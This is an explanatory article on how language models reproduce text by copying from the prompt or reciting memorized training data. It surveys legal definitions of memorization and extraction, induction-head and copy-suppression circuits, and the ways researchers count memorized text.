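# Copying from the prompt and reciting training data in language models

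## How a model can repeat text from its prompt or from its training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it by running an enormous collection of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. The trained model can produce the same word-for-word copy of a passage for two different reasons. The passage may be in the prompt, which is the text a user has just supplied, or training may have left it recoverable from the model's internal numbers.

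*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a user who types "Repeat after me" into a good chatbot, followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which begins "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive". The chatbot returns the sentence. It would do the same with a sentence the user had just made up, so the answer doesn't show that the model retained anything of the novel. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, only the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and it continued with the text of the book. That prompt didn't mention Privet Drive, so the address had to come from the model.

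The difference matters because copying from the prompt is usually useful, while reciting training text may be harmful. Somebody who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for clause nine wants an exact quotation. But a model may also recite a stranger's home address or a chapter of a novel from its training data, and *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on training models to recite less, lists privacy and copyright among the dangers. Copying from the prompt can also cause harm. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024) counts a model as violating copyright if it repeats a copyrighted story that the user pasted in. Recitation can also be harmless. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, note that a model may recite the alphabetical list of US states, or a novel in the public domain, without infringing copyright. The remedies differ too, because a user can delete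 a document from a prompt but not text that the model retained from training, which is there for every user.

### Prediction, weights and context

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

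P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The product is unforgiving. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, a 50-token passage comes out whole about once in 200 attempts; at 99 percent, about three times in five. Reliable reproduction of a long passage therefore needs near-certainty at almost every step, and that certainty has to have a source.

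The probabilities depend on both the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every prompt. The context is all the text the model can read when it predicts the next token, which is the prompt plus anything the model has already written. Copying from the prompt depends on the weights because the model learned to copy during training, and recall depends on the context because it needs a cue such as "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". The difference is that the information about the particular passage is in the context when the model copies and in the weights when it recalls. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with a deliberately trivial model that outputs its prompt unchanged. With the right prompt, it will "generate" a newspaper article or the plans for an electro-mechanical trombone without having memorized either.

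Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers at each token's position and add to those numbers at each layer. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It assigns a weight to each position so far, with the weights adding up to one, and adds the weighted mixture of information to the current position. An MLP layer, also called a feedforward block, transforms the information at one position without looking at the others. Ferrando and colleagues describe one interpretation in which the layer's units work like entries in a lookup table, each detecting a pattern and adding a stored response. After the last layer, the model converts the accumulated numbers into a score for every possible next token.

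The components' outputs are added together, so each contributes separately to the score of a token such as "Privet". An attention head that reads the word from the prompt can raise that score in the same step as components that respond to the opening of a widely copied novel. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. The architecture alone doesn't justify assigning copying to the attention heads and recall to the MLP layers. An MLP layer at the position of "Durs" can use "Mr. and Mrs." only because attention brought that information there, and attention heads have trained weights too.

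At each step, the model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule chooses one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from small effects of hardware and software. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Greedy decoding is convenient for testing because it removes the randomness of sampling, but it can miss a passage that the model would produce in one sampled run out of a hundred.

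### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay for lawyers, and its main contribution is to separate three things that litigants had been running together. A model has memorized a training text when somebody can reconstruct from it, by any means at all, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific text. Regurgitation is the output of a near-exact copy of training text, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation on purpose: a user sets out to get the copy and succeeds. Memorization is thus a state of the model, which training brings about and which persists whether or not anyone prompts for it. The other two are events that happen when the model runs. (Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" more narrowly, for unintended output only, and remark that researchers have rarely measured how often that occurs. The wider sense has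 the advantage that one can apply it without knowing what the user wanted.)

Under these definitions, text can count as memorized even if the model never outputs it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores every page of a scanned book but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search display. Whether a model that has memorized a book is legally a copy of it is a separate question for the courts.

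Training on a text does not guarantee that the model memorizes it. Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the opening sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama models, and it responded with a fluent pastiche. The pastiche included the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt, but the model did not reproduce the book's wording at any prompt length. It had retained something about the novel, but this method could not recover the text. Another method might succeed, so a failed extraction is much weaker evidence about memorization than a successful one.

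Taken literally, these definitions make the reply to "Repeat after me" regurgitation, since it exactly matches a training text, and regurgitation is supposed to imply memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject that reading and call the reply copying from the prompt. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem in the original 2021 paper on extraction from language models. They found no simple way to fix their definition, so they barred such prompts. Some such exclusion seems unavoidable, because a match with the training data means little unless one also checks what was in the prompt.

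### Four cases

The two questions together, whether the passage is in the prompt and whether it is in the training data, give four cases.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Copying, recall or both; an exact match can't separate them. Example: "Repeat after me" and a famous first sentence | Copying. Example: "Repeat after me" and a sentence written for the test |
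| Not in the prompt | Recall from the weights, if the passage is long and hard to guess. Example: the novel continued from "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" | Prediction from a pattern, or coincidence. Example: a run of calendar dates |

Copying purely from the prompt is easy to demonstrate. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody they had written, which begins "Spice... The final seasoning". ChatGPT repeated both equally well, though it is very unlikely to have memorized the parody.

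A model can also output a passage exactly when the passage was in neither its prompt nor its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model still completed exactly after the researchers had filtered them out of its training data. One prompt lists consecutive days and dates from Friday, December 19, and another breaks off partway through the alphabet. Anyone could continue these without having seen the passage. A few of the listed passages belong in the top row of the table because the model can copy them from the prompt, such as a heading about crime and punishment that the prompt already contains twice in full. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that near-duplicates of the filtered text may have stayed in the training data. That would matter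 much more for a paragraph of prose than for a list of dates, where it would hardly matter at all.

A model may also appear to recall text that it could have guessed. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes rote memorization of particular strings from learning patterns of the language, which also lets a model produce strings it never saw. It argues that some current measures greatly exaggerate memorization by ignoring this learning. Cooper and colleagues tested how much guessing matters with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They gave it 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 passages from entries newer than the training data. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the old passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so good guessing could account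 for roughly a quarter of the apparent recall. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74 percent of the old passages and for one new passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Cooper gives 50 tokens, about 37 English words, as the usual minimum for a claim of extraction.

The cases are not sharply separated, because a text published after a model's training can contain passages the model saw during training. In a related experiment on whole novels, Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published after the model's training, as text the model could not have seen. But the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model almost certainly had seen, so they had to remove such quotations first.

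Copying and recitation can also be hard to tell apart, because a prompt can contain part of a passage. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for this reason. The paper used one model to write a plot summary of each excerpt from a book, in the same order and at about half the length, and a second model to expand the summary in the author's style. It removed five-word stretches that also appeared in the prompt, then counted any remaining run of five matching words as memorized. A four-word phrase from the summary plus one guessed word would still count. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. For the short ones, nobody can say how much of the text came from the summary.

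Copying is hard to tell from recitation when the whole passage is in both the prompt and the training data. Cooper and colleagues ran "Repeat after me" on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, asking it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1 percent of the old texts and 70.6 percent of the new ones exactly. Having trained on a text made no measurable difference, so a successful repetition is not evidence of memorization.

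The weights may still contribute when a model repeats a text it has memorized. At the 0.74 percent rate above, 3,000 Wikipedia passages would include about twenty memorized ones, far too few to shift the average noticeably even if the weights helped with every one. With the opening of *Harry Potter*, by contrast, the model gives the right continuation a very high probability even without the sentence in the prompt, so when the sentence is there, the prompt and the weights favour the same next token. To separate their effects, researchers have to examine the components inside the model, or change a word in the prompt's version and see which version the model produces.

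### Output becomes context

A passage's place in the table can change during a single answer. A model generates text in a loop: it predicts a token, adds the token to the context, and predicts again from the longer text. When Llama begins to continue "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the words "Privet Drive" are not in the context, but one sentence later they are. The passage is then in both the context and the weights, so if the user asks for the sentence again, or the model returns to it, the second version may be a copy of the first.

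The same thing happens within one long recital. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening, generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. After the first page or so, the model was continuing text that was nearly all its own. It still had to recall the plot from its weights, but it needs to recall a recurring name or address only once and can then copy it from the context. The length of a recital therefore overstates, by some unknown amount, how many of its tokens depended on recall.

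*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to repeat it, and that this effect is stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Memorized sentences are very probable once their opening words have appeared, so one would expect them to be especially prone to this effect, though the experiment did not test them separately.

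Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared what happens inside a model when it falls into a loop on its own and when it copies a loop from its prompt. They cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had the small open Pythia models continue them with greedy decoding. 82 percent of the outputs fell into a loop. For each loop, they built a second prompt that already contained the looping phrase twice, so that from the start the model would produce the same words by copying. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two attention heads favoured continuing the loop under both kinds of prompt. With the cut sentences, these heads reached full strength only at the second repetition, once the model's own output had added enough repeated text to the context. Other heads were active under only one kind of prompt.

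Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions, whatever caused them, switch on the copying behaviour, and the timing is consistent with this. But they read off which token each head favoured and did not disable any heads to see whether the loop would stop. They also did not select the looping phrases from known training passages. The idea that a model switches from recall to copying when it repeats a sentence it has recited is therefore still an inference by analogy, though a fairly natural one.

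## Circuit studies of copying from the prompt

To study copying on its own, researchers give a model a random string of tokens followed by the same string again. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰ different strings of 25 tokens, so the model cannot have stored the string in training and must use the first copy to predict the second correctly. In very small models, researchers have traced the mechanism down to the weights. Copying requires two attention heads in different layers, which together form an induction circuit.

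### The induction circuit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart models with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They treat each head as two separable mechanisms. The query-key part determines which earlier positions the head reads, and the output-value part determines what the head then adds to the current position. Write xᵢ for the list of numbers at position i, and W for the matrices that training fixes. Then:

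score: sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

attention: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output: hᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

The first line compares a query from the current position i with a key from position j. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into the head's attention weights, with the sum running over all positions up to i. The third line gives the weighted mixture that the head adds to position i. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant, which changes nothing here.)

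Suppose a prompt contains a string of 97 random words beginning "plum gate owl seven", and the string then starts again with "plum gate owl". The correct next word is "seven".

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier word to the current position. The fourth position then holds both its own word, "seven", and a record of the word before it, "owl". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current word, "owl", and its keys from the records of preceding words. The query matches the key at the fourth position because the record there is "owl". The output-value part then copies "seven" from that position and raises its score as the next word. Once the model has written "seven", the same operation locates the fifth word, and so on to the end of the string.

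The softmax gives most of the attention to the matching position if its score is far enough above the others. Suppose there are 100 positions so far, and the match has a score of 8 while the other 99 have a score of 0. The match then receives exp(8) / (exp(8) + 99), or about 97 percent of the attention. With a score of 4 it would receive only 36 percent. In a longer prompt with 10,000 positions, even a score of 8 would attract just 23 percent. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random strings less well as the distance to the first copy grew, while models with a component built for copying copied them almost perfectly with fewer induction heads. The spread of attention over more positions may be part of the reason the ordinary models got worse with distance.

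The circuit needs two layers because a single head computes its score from the numbers at two positions, and the numbers at "seven" don't indicate the preceding word until another head has written it there. A one-layer model can make words that have already appeared more likely, but it can't pick out the one that followed "owl" last time.

There is at least one other way to build an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw signs of it in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that stores each token's position along with its content. In this method, the first head finds the earlier "owl" and retrieves its position, and the second head shifts that position forward by one.

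In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend. They run a repeated random string through the model and compute a prefix-matching score, also called an induction score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it for a string of N tokens followed by one repetition as

I = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁

where the n in the subscript stands for N and i runs over the second copy except its last token. In the example, i is 100 and N is 97, so the formula picks out the attention from position 100 to position 4. The score is the average of this over the string. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.011.

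A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require that the head's output raise that token's logit. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit.

### When the heads form

The original evidence dates from 2021 and 2022 and is strongest for models far smaller than those in use today. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, and the heads kept working on a random string repeated three times. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the account in similar models by replacing the heads' real attention with an idealized version. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact one-token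 matches recovered about 65 percent, and also matching on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent. The simple circuit therefore describes these heads well but incompletely.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one ordinary attention layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which for the large models was only 1 or 2 percent of the total. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. (Training on longer contexts delays the heads, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).)

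They illustrated the change with the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes. The second is stronger evidence, because a general improvement in the model's knowledge of English, or of the novel, would not explain it.

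Heads and abilities might appear together because they have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers at all. Olsson and colleagues tested this with two kinds of experiment. In one, they changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the other, they disabled heads one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the improvement on later tokens came from the induction heads. They did not run these ablations on the large models, and called their evidence there correlational.

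They also proposed that induction heads might account for most of what models learn from their context, including tasks taught by examples in the prompt. That broader hypothesis now looks too strong. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling induction heads hurt learning from examples less than disabling function-vector heads, a different group whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. Disabling induction heads did more damage to ordinary prediction late in a text, and the damage grew with position. This fits their role in copying, since a later token has more earlier text to match.

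### How many heads do the copying

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures copying as an "induction gain". The prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the average losses were 12.61 and 0.21, which means the model gave a typical token a probability of about three in a million the first time and 81 percent the second time.

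GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang replaced the outputs of the five with the highest induction scores by constant averages, which removed 60.8 percent of the gain. Doing the same to a group of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7 percent, while doing it to thirty other heads removed about 2 percent. Wang had chosen the group without looking at behaviour. He calculated from the weights which heads write information in a form that other heads can read, and clustered heads with unusually strong connections.

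The other 25 heads do more than weakly duplicate the main five. When Wang froze them and left the five unfrozen, 72.9 percent of the gain disappeared. But freezing only the previous-token head with the strongest connection to all five removed just 1.9 percent, so other heads evidently supply the same information when that head is frozen.

In larger models, the highest-scoring heads were an even poorer guide to what the model needs.

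| Model | Five highest-scoring heads | Whole group | Heads in the group | Same number of heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 of 144 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 of 384 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 of 720 | 23.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 of 1,024 | 2.9% |

*Share of the induction gain destroyed by freezing each set of heads, from Wang.*

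GPT-2 medium is the clearest case. Losing its five top induction heads barely affected its copying, but losing the other 42 heads in the group while keeping those five destroyed three quarters of the gain. So the five heads are neither necessary nor sufficient for copying. The result for GPT-2 large is less clear, because freezing the group also badly damaged its predictions of ordinary text. (A figure above 100 percent means the model predicted the second block worse than the first.) A group of 443 heads is also too large to count as an explanation, since it shows where the copying happens but not what each head does.

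MLP layers also contribute to copying. Wang froze the 1,000 MLP units in GPT-2 small with the strongest connections to the five induction heads, which are fewer than 3 percent of the model's MLP units. This removed 19.5 percent of the gain, while freezing random units removed 0.1 percent. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing a model's best induction head with removing the whole MLP layer beside it, and found that the MLP layer mattered as much or more. This comparison is weaker evidence because removing an entire layer damages much else, but both results count against a strict division in which attention handles copying and MLP layers handle recall.

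Ablations in models with several billion parameters give similar results. Bajaj and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They listed 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. In the chat versions, disabling a hundred induction heads instead of one lowered this probability from 0.42 to 0.02 percent in Qwen and from 4.3 to 1.4 percent in Mistral. In Llama it stayed near 0.06 percent, below the 0.2 percent that an even spread over the 500 words would give, so there was no preference for the original next word that ablation could remove. These probabilities are low even with only one head disabled, presumably because one repeated word is weak evidence that the list is about to repeat.

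Disabling random heads usually raised the probability, so general damage does not explain the result. Disabling induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than disabling the same number throughout the model. In a more natural test of copying, Bajaj and colleagues also gave Llama and Qwen ten example lists of 14 letters to copy in order. Removing induction heads again did more harm than removing random heads.

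Disabling induction heads reduces copying by widely varying amounts. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) disabled the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model, and the model's accuracy on combinations it had been shown fell from 66 to 26 percent in one comparison and from 81 to 56 percent in another. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that larger models implement the same core principle in a more complex way. The ablations support that conclusion. Induction heads clearly contribute to copying in large models, but nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a large model like the one Elhage and colleagues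 had for their two-layer model.

### Heads that suppress copying

Models also contain heads that work against copying, which complicates ablation results. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that attend to the right token and lower its score, and so seemed to favour wrong answers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of these heads, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, using the phrase "All's fair in love and war". After "and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word is already in the context. Because the model is predicting "love", L10H7 attends from "and" back to that word and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

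The weights of L10H7 imply that, for 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens the head suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how far the model's predictions on web text moved from those of the intact model. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. This is an unusually complete account of one component, although they did not explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

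Suppression appears to develop later in training than copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used sentences in which one of two names occurs twice and the other name is the right answer. The Pythia models went through a stage of doing worse than chance because they favoured the repeated name, and the heads that lower that name's score developed afterwards. In a toy model that sorts lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found that a suppressing head makes small adjustments to a dominant copying head. The two heads worked in parallel, and the suppressing head received none of the copying head's output, so it can't have been correcting errors in that output, which is one proposed explanation for suppression in GPT-2.

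Suppression can hide the importance of a copying head, so an ablation that changes little is poor evidence that the head was doing nothing. When a prompt says that John and Mary went to a store and Mary then gave a bottle of milk to someone, GPT-2 small names "John" as the recipient, mainly because three heads copy that name. If a researcher disables those three heads, L10H7 and a similar head suppress the name less, which partly offsets the drop in the score of "John". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the model's compensation in this task to the two suppressing heads. Backup heads, which begin to copy the name when the usual ones stop, provide some of the rest.

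L10H7 responds to a predicted word that is already in the context, regardless of why the model predicted it. It should therefore also lower the score of a word that the model recalled from its weights, if that word is in the prompt. This is an inference from the mechanism, since McDougall and colleagues did not separate copied from recalled predictions. It suggests that copying and recall share at least one component near the output. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether heads that researchers thought favored true facts over false prompts may simply suppress copying.

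### Copying text that has a meaning

Random strings isolate copying, but people rarely ask a model to copy nonsense. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have a second way to copy meaningful text, using heads that transfer whole words or names instead of single tokens. Olsson and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a head that copied random tokens and also matched words with their translations in English, French and German.

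Feucht and colleagues used activation patching in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompt contained random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then repeated, and the prompt ended where "waxwing" was due again. The researchers replaced the first copy with unrelated tokens, so there was nothing to copy, then restored one head's output from the original run at the position just before the word. Heads that copy single tokens, called token induction heads, raise the probability of the next token. Some heads also raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, which suggests they were carrying the entire word. These concept induction heads attend to the end of a word, while token induction heads attend to the next token.

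In Llama 2, removing token induction heads ruined the copying of lists of random tokens but left translation largely intact. Removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect its copying of random tokens. The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words when either kind alone was removed. Results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo, but the separation between the two kinds was less clear in Pythia.

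Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of Llama 2's token induction heads and asked it to repeat a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. The model paraphrased the sentence instead. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and rearranged the ending, but kept the sense. Llama 3 8B, with the same number of heads removed, rewrote four lines of Python containing a loop as an equivalent single statement. Verbatim copying of sentences thus depends on the token route, even though the concept route can convey most of the content.

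This limits what random strings can reveal. They can be used to show that models can copy text they haven't stored, and to identify heads that take part. But they test only the token route, and by design they exclude any contribution from text stored in the weights. The usual measure, induction gain, is also unreliable on text the model knows. It is the drop in loss between the first copy and the second. If a model has memorized a passage, its loss on the first copy is already close to zero, so the gain would be tiny even if the copying heads were working at full strength.

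Attention patterns also do not establish whether a model is copying from the prompt or reciting training data. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and then repeated its opening sentences. One head attended from each repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence and raised the score of the right continuation, just as it did with random tokens. A model that had memorized the paragraph would have predicted "Privet Drive" without that head. If disabling the head left the repetition word-perfect, the text could have come from another token head, the concept route, or memorization in the weights.

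With its token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased the passage from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, so whatever its weights retained of the book did not restore the exact wording. To test whether the weights help with copying, one could disable the same heads while the model copies two sets of passages, one that it can recite from a short cue and one published after its training. If the weights help, the copies of the first set should stay closer to the original.

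## Corpus counts of memorized text and what copying does to them

To compare passages that a model has memorized with passages it hasn't, researchers first need to tell them apart. They can do this when the training data are public by giving the model the beginnings of many passages and counting how many it continues word for word. Developers often publish such a count when they release a model. But some prompts contain everything the model needs to continue them, so the count includes copying as well as recall.

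### Four measures of memorization

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, use a yes-or-no definition. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if there is a prompt p, k tokens long, such that

p followed by s occurs in the training data, and greedy(p) = s

where greedy(p) is the model's continuation of p under greedy decoding. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

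Greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage because of one token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. After a 50-token prompt, the model ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row and then ranked it second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead and never returned to the text. With random sampling, each attempt had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

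Their alternative is probabilistic extraction. If a single sample produces the continuation with probability q, then n samples produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Computing q doesn't require sampling, because q is the product of the token probabilities, which the model can compute in one pass over the passage. If each token of a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.98, q is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and the probability that ten samples produce the continuation at least once is about 0.99. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, although almost two in three single samples would differ from it in at least one token.

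Greedy counts can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how often people query the model. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3 percent of them under greedy decoding, but unlimited sampling could produce 9.04 percent. The rest could never appear because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which ruled out any passage with a less likely token. With few samples, the greedy figure was too high, since it took more than 17 samples per email before 1.3 percent of the emails had an even chance of appearing. The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but a lower rate under sampling.

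Neither measure takes account of how well the model would have done without training on the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured that difference directly:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the documents, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the share of tokens in document x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. If models that trained on x get 80 percent of its tokens right and the others get 50 percent, x scores 0.3. Estimating this score requires training many models. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not.

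*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a stricter version called contextual memorization. When a model trains on other text, its loss on an unseen string at first falls, because the model is learning the language, and later rises, because the model is overfitting the strings it does see. The contextual measure uses the lowest point as its baseline:

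mem(s) = (L_out − L_in) / L_out

L_out is the lowest loss on the string s that the model reaches when it trains without s, and L_in is its loss on s when it trains with s. The score is zero unless L_in is below L_out. If L_out is 0.8 and L_in is 0.2, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.75.

The four measures would treat the same texts quite differently, even if a model could complete all of them exactly.

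| | A list of consecutive dates | A software licence with thousands of copies | A private letter that occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-extractability | Extractable | Extractable | Extractable |
| Probabilistic extraction | High | High | High |
| Counterfactual memorization | Near zero | Near zero, because other copies remain | High |
| Contextual memorization | Near zero | High only if training leaves out every copy | High |

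*Expected results under each definition.*

Zhang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. An old press report in capital letters scored 0.65, while one of many articles about stock options generated from the same template scored 0.04. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A page of a bestselling novel that thousands of websites quote would score close to zero, even though it would be among the easiest texts to extract. Counterfactual memorization is therefore useful for finding rare text that a model has retained, but it is a poor guide to copyright.

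### Model size, duplication and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues made the first large count of memorized text across models of different sizes. They studied the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They gave each model sequences from the Pile with the last 50 tokens removed and checked whether it could supply the missing tokens. These models are now old and small, but later work still uses the method.

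The share of sequences that the models completed rose with the logarithm of model size, the number of copies in the Pile, and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced a sequence with only a few copies. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt.

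These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose many heavily duplicated sequences. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, the largest model supplied the last 50 tokens 7 percent of the time and the smallest 4 percent. A GPT-2 model trained on a different collection did so 2 percent of the time. From these comparisons, they estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

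The effect of prompt length could arise because a longer prompt identifies the passage more precisely, which helps recall, or because it contains more names, headings and phrases that the model can copy. Carlini and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that some memorized text appears only when the prompt is long enough. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that vary the added context, because the count alone is not enough.

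GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, served as a control for guessing. On the duplicate-heavy sample, it completed about 6 percent of the sequences, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens and common phrases. By that comparison, about 15 percent of the sequences GPT-Neo completed needed no training on the Pile. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones, so better guessing alone does not explain why larger GPT-Neo models completed more sequences. However, GPT-2 was also trained on web text and may have memorized some of the same phrases, so 15 percent may overestimate guessing.

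An exact-match test can also miss memorized text. A quotation or line of code may occur in many documents with different continuations, and the model may recite one the researchers weren't looking for. For sequences with 100 copies, 15.8 percent of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 percent occurred somewhere in the training data.

### How copying gets into the count

*Understanding the Interplay* lists "PLEASE COME TO MEXICO CITY", repeated over and over, among the strings extractable from Pythia 1B. Once the phrase has appeared in the prompt, induction heads can keep repeating it indefinitely, even if the weights store nothing about the page it came from. The string still counts as memorized because that page was in the training data and the output matches it.

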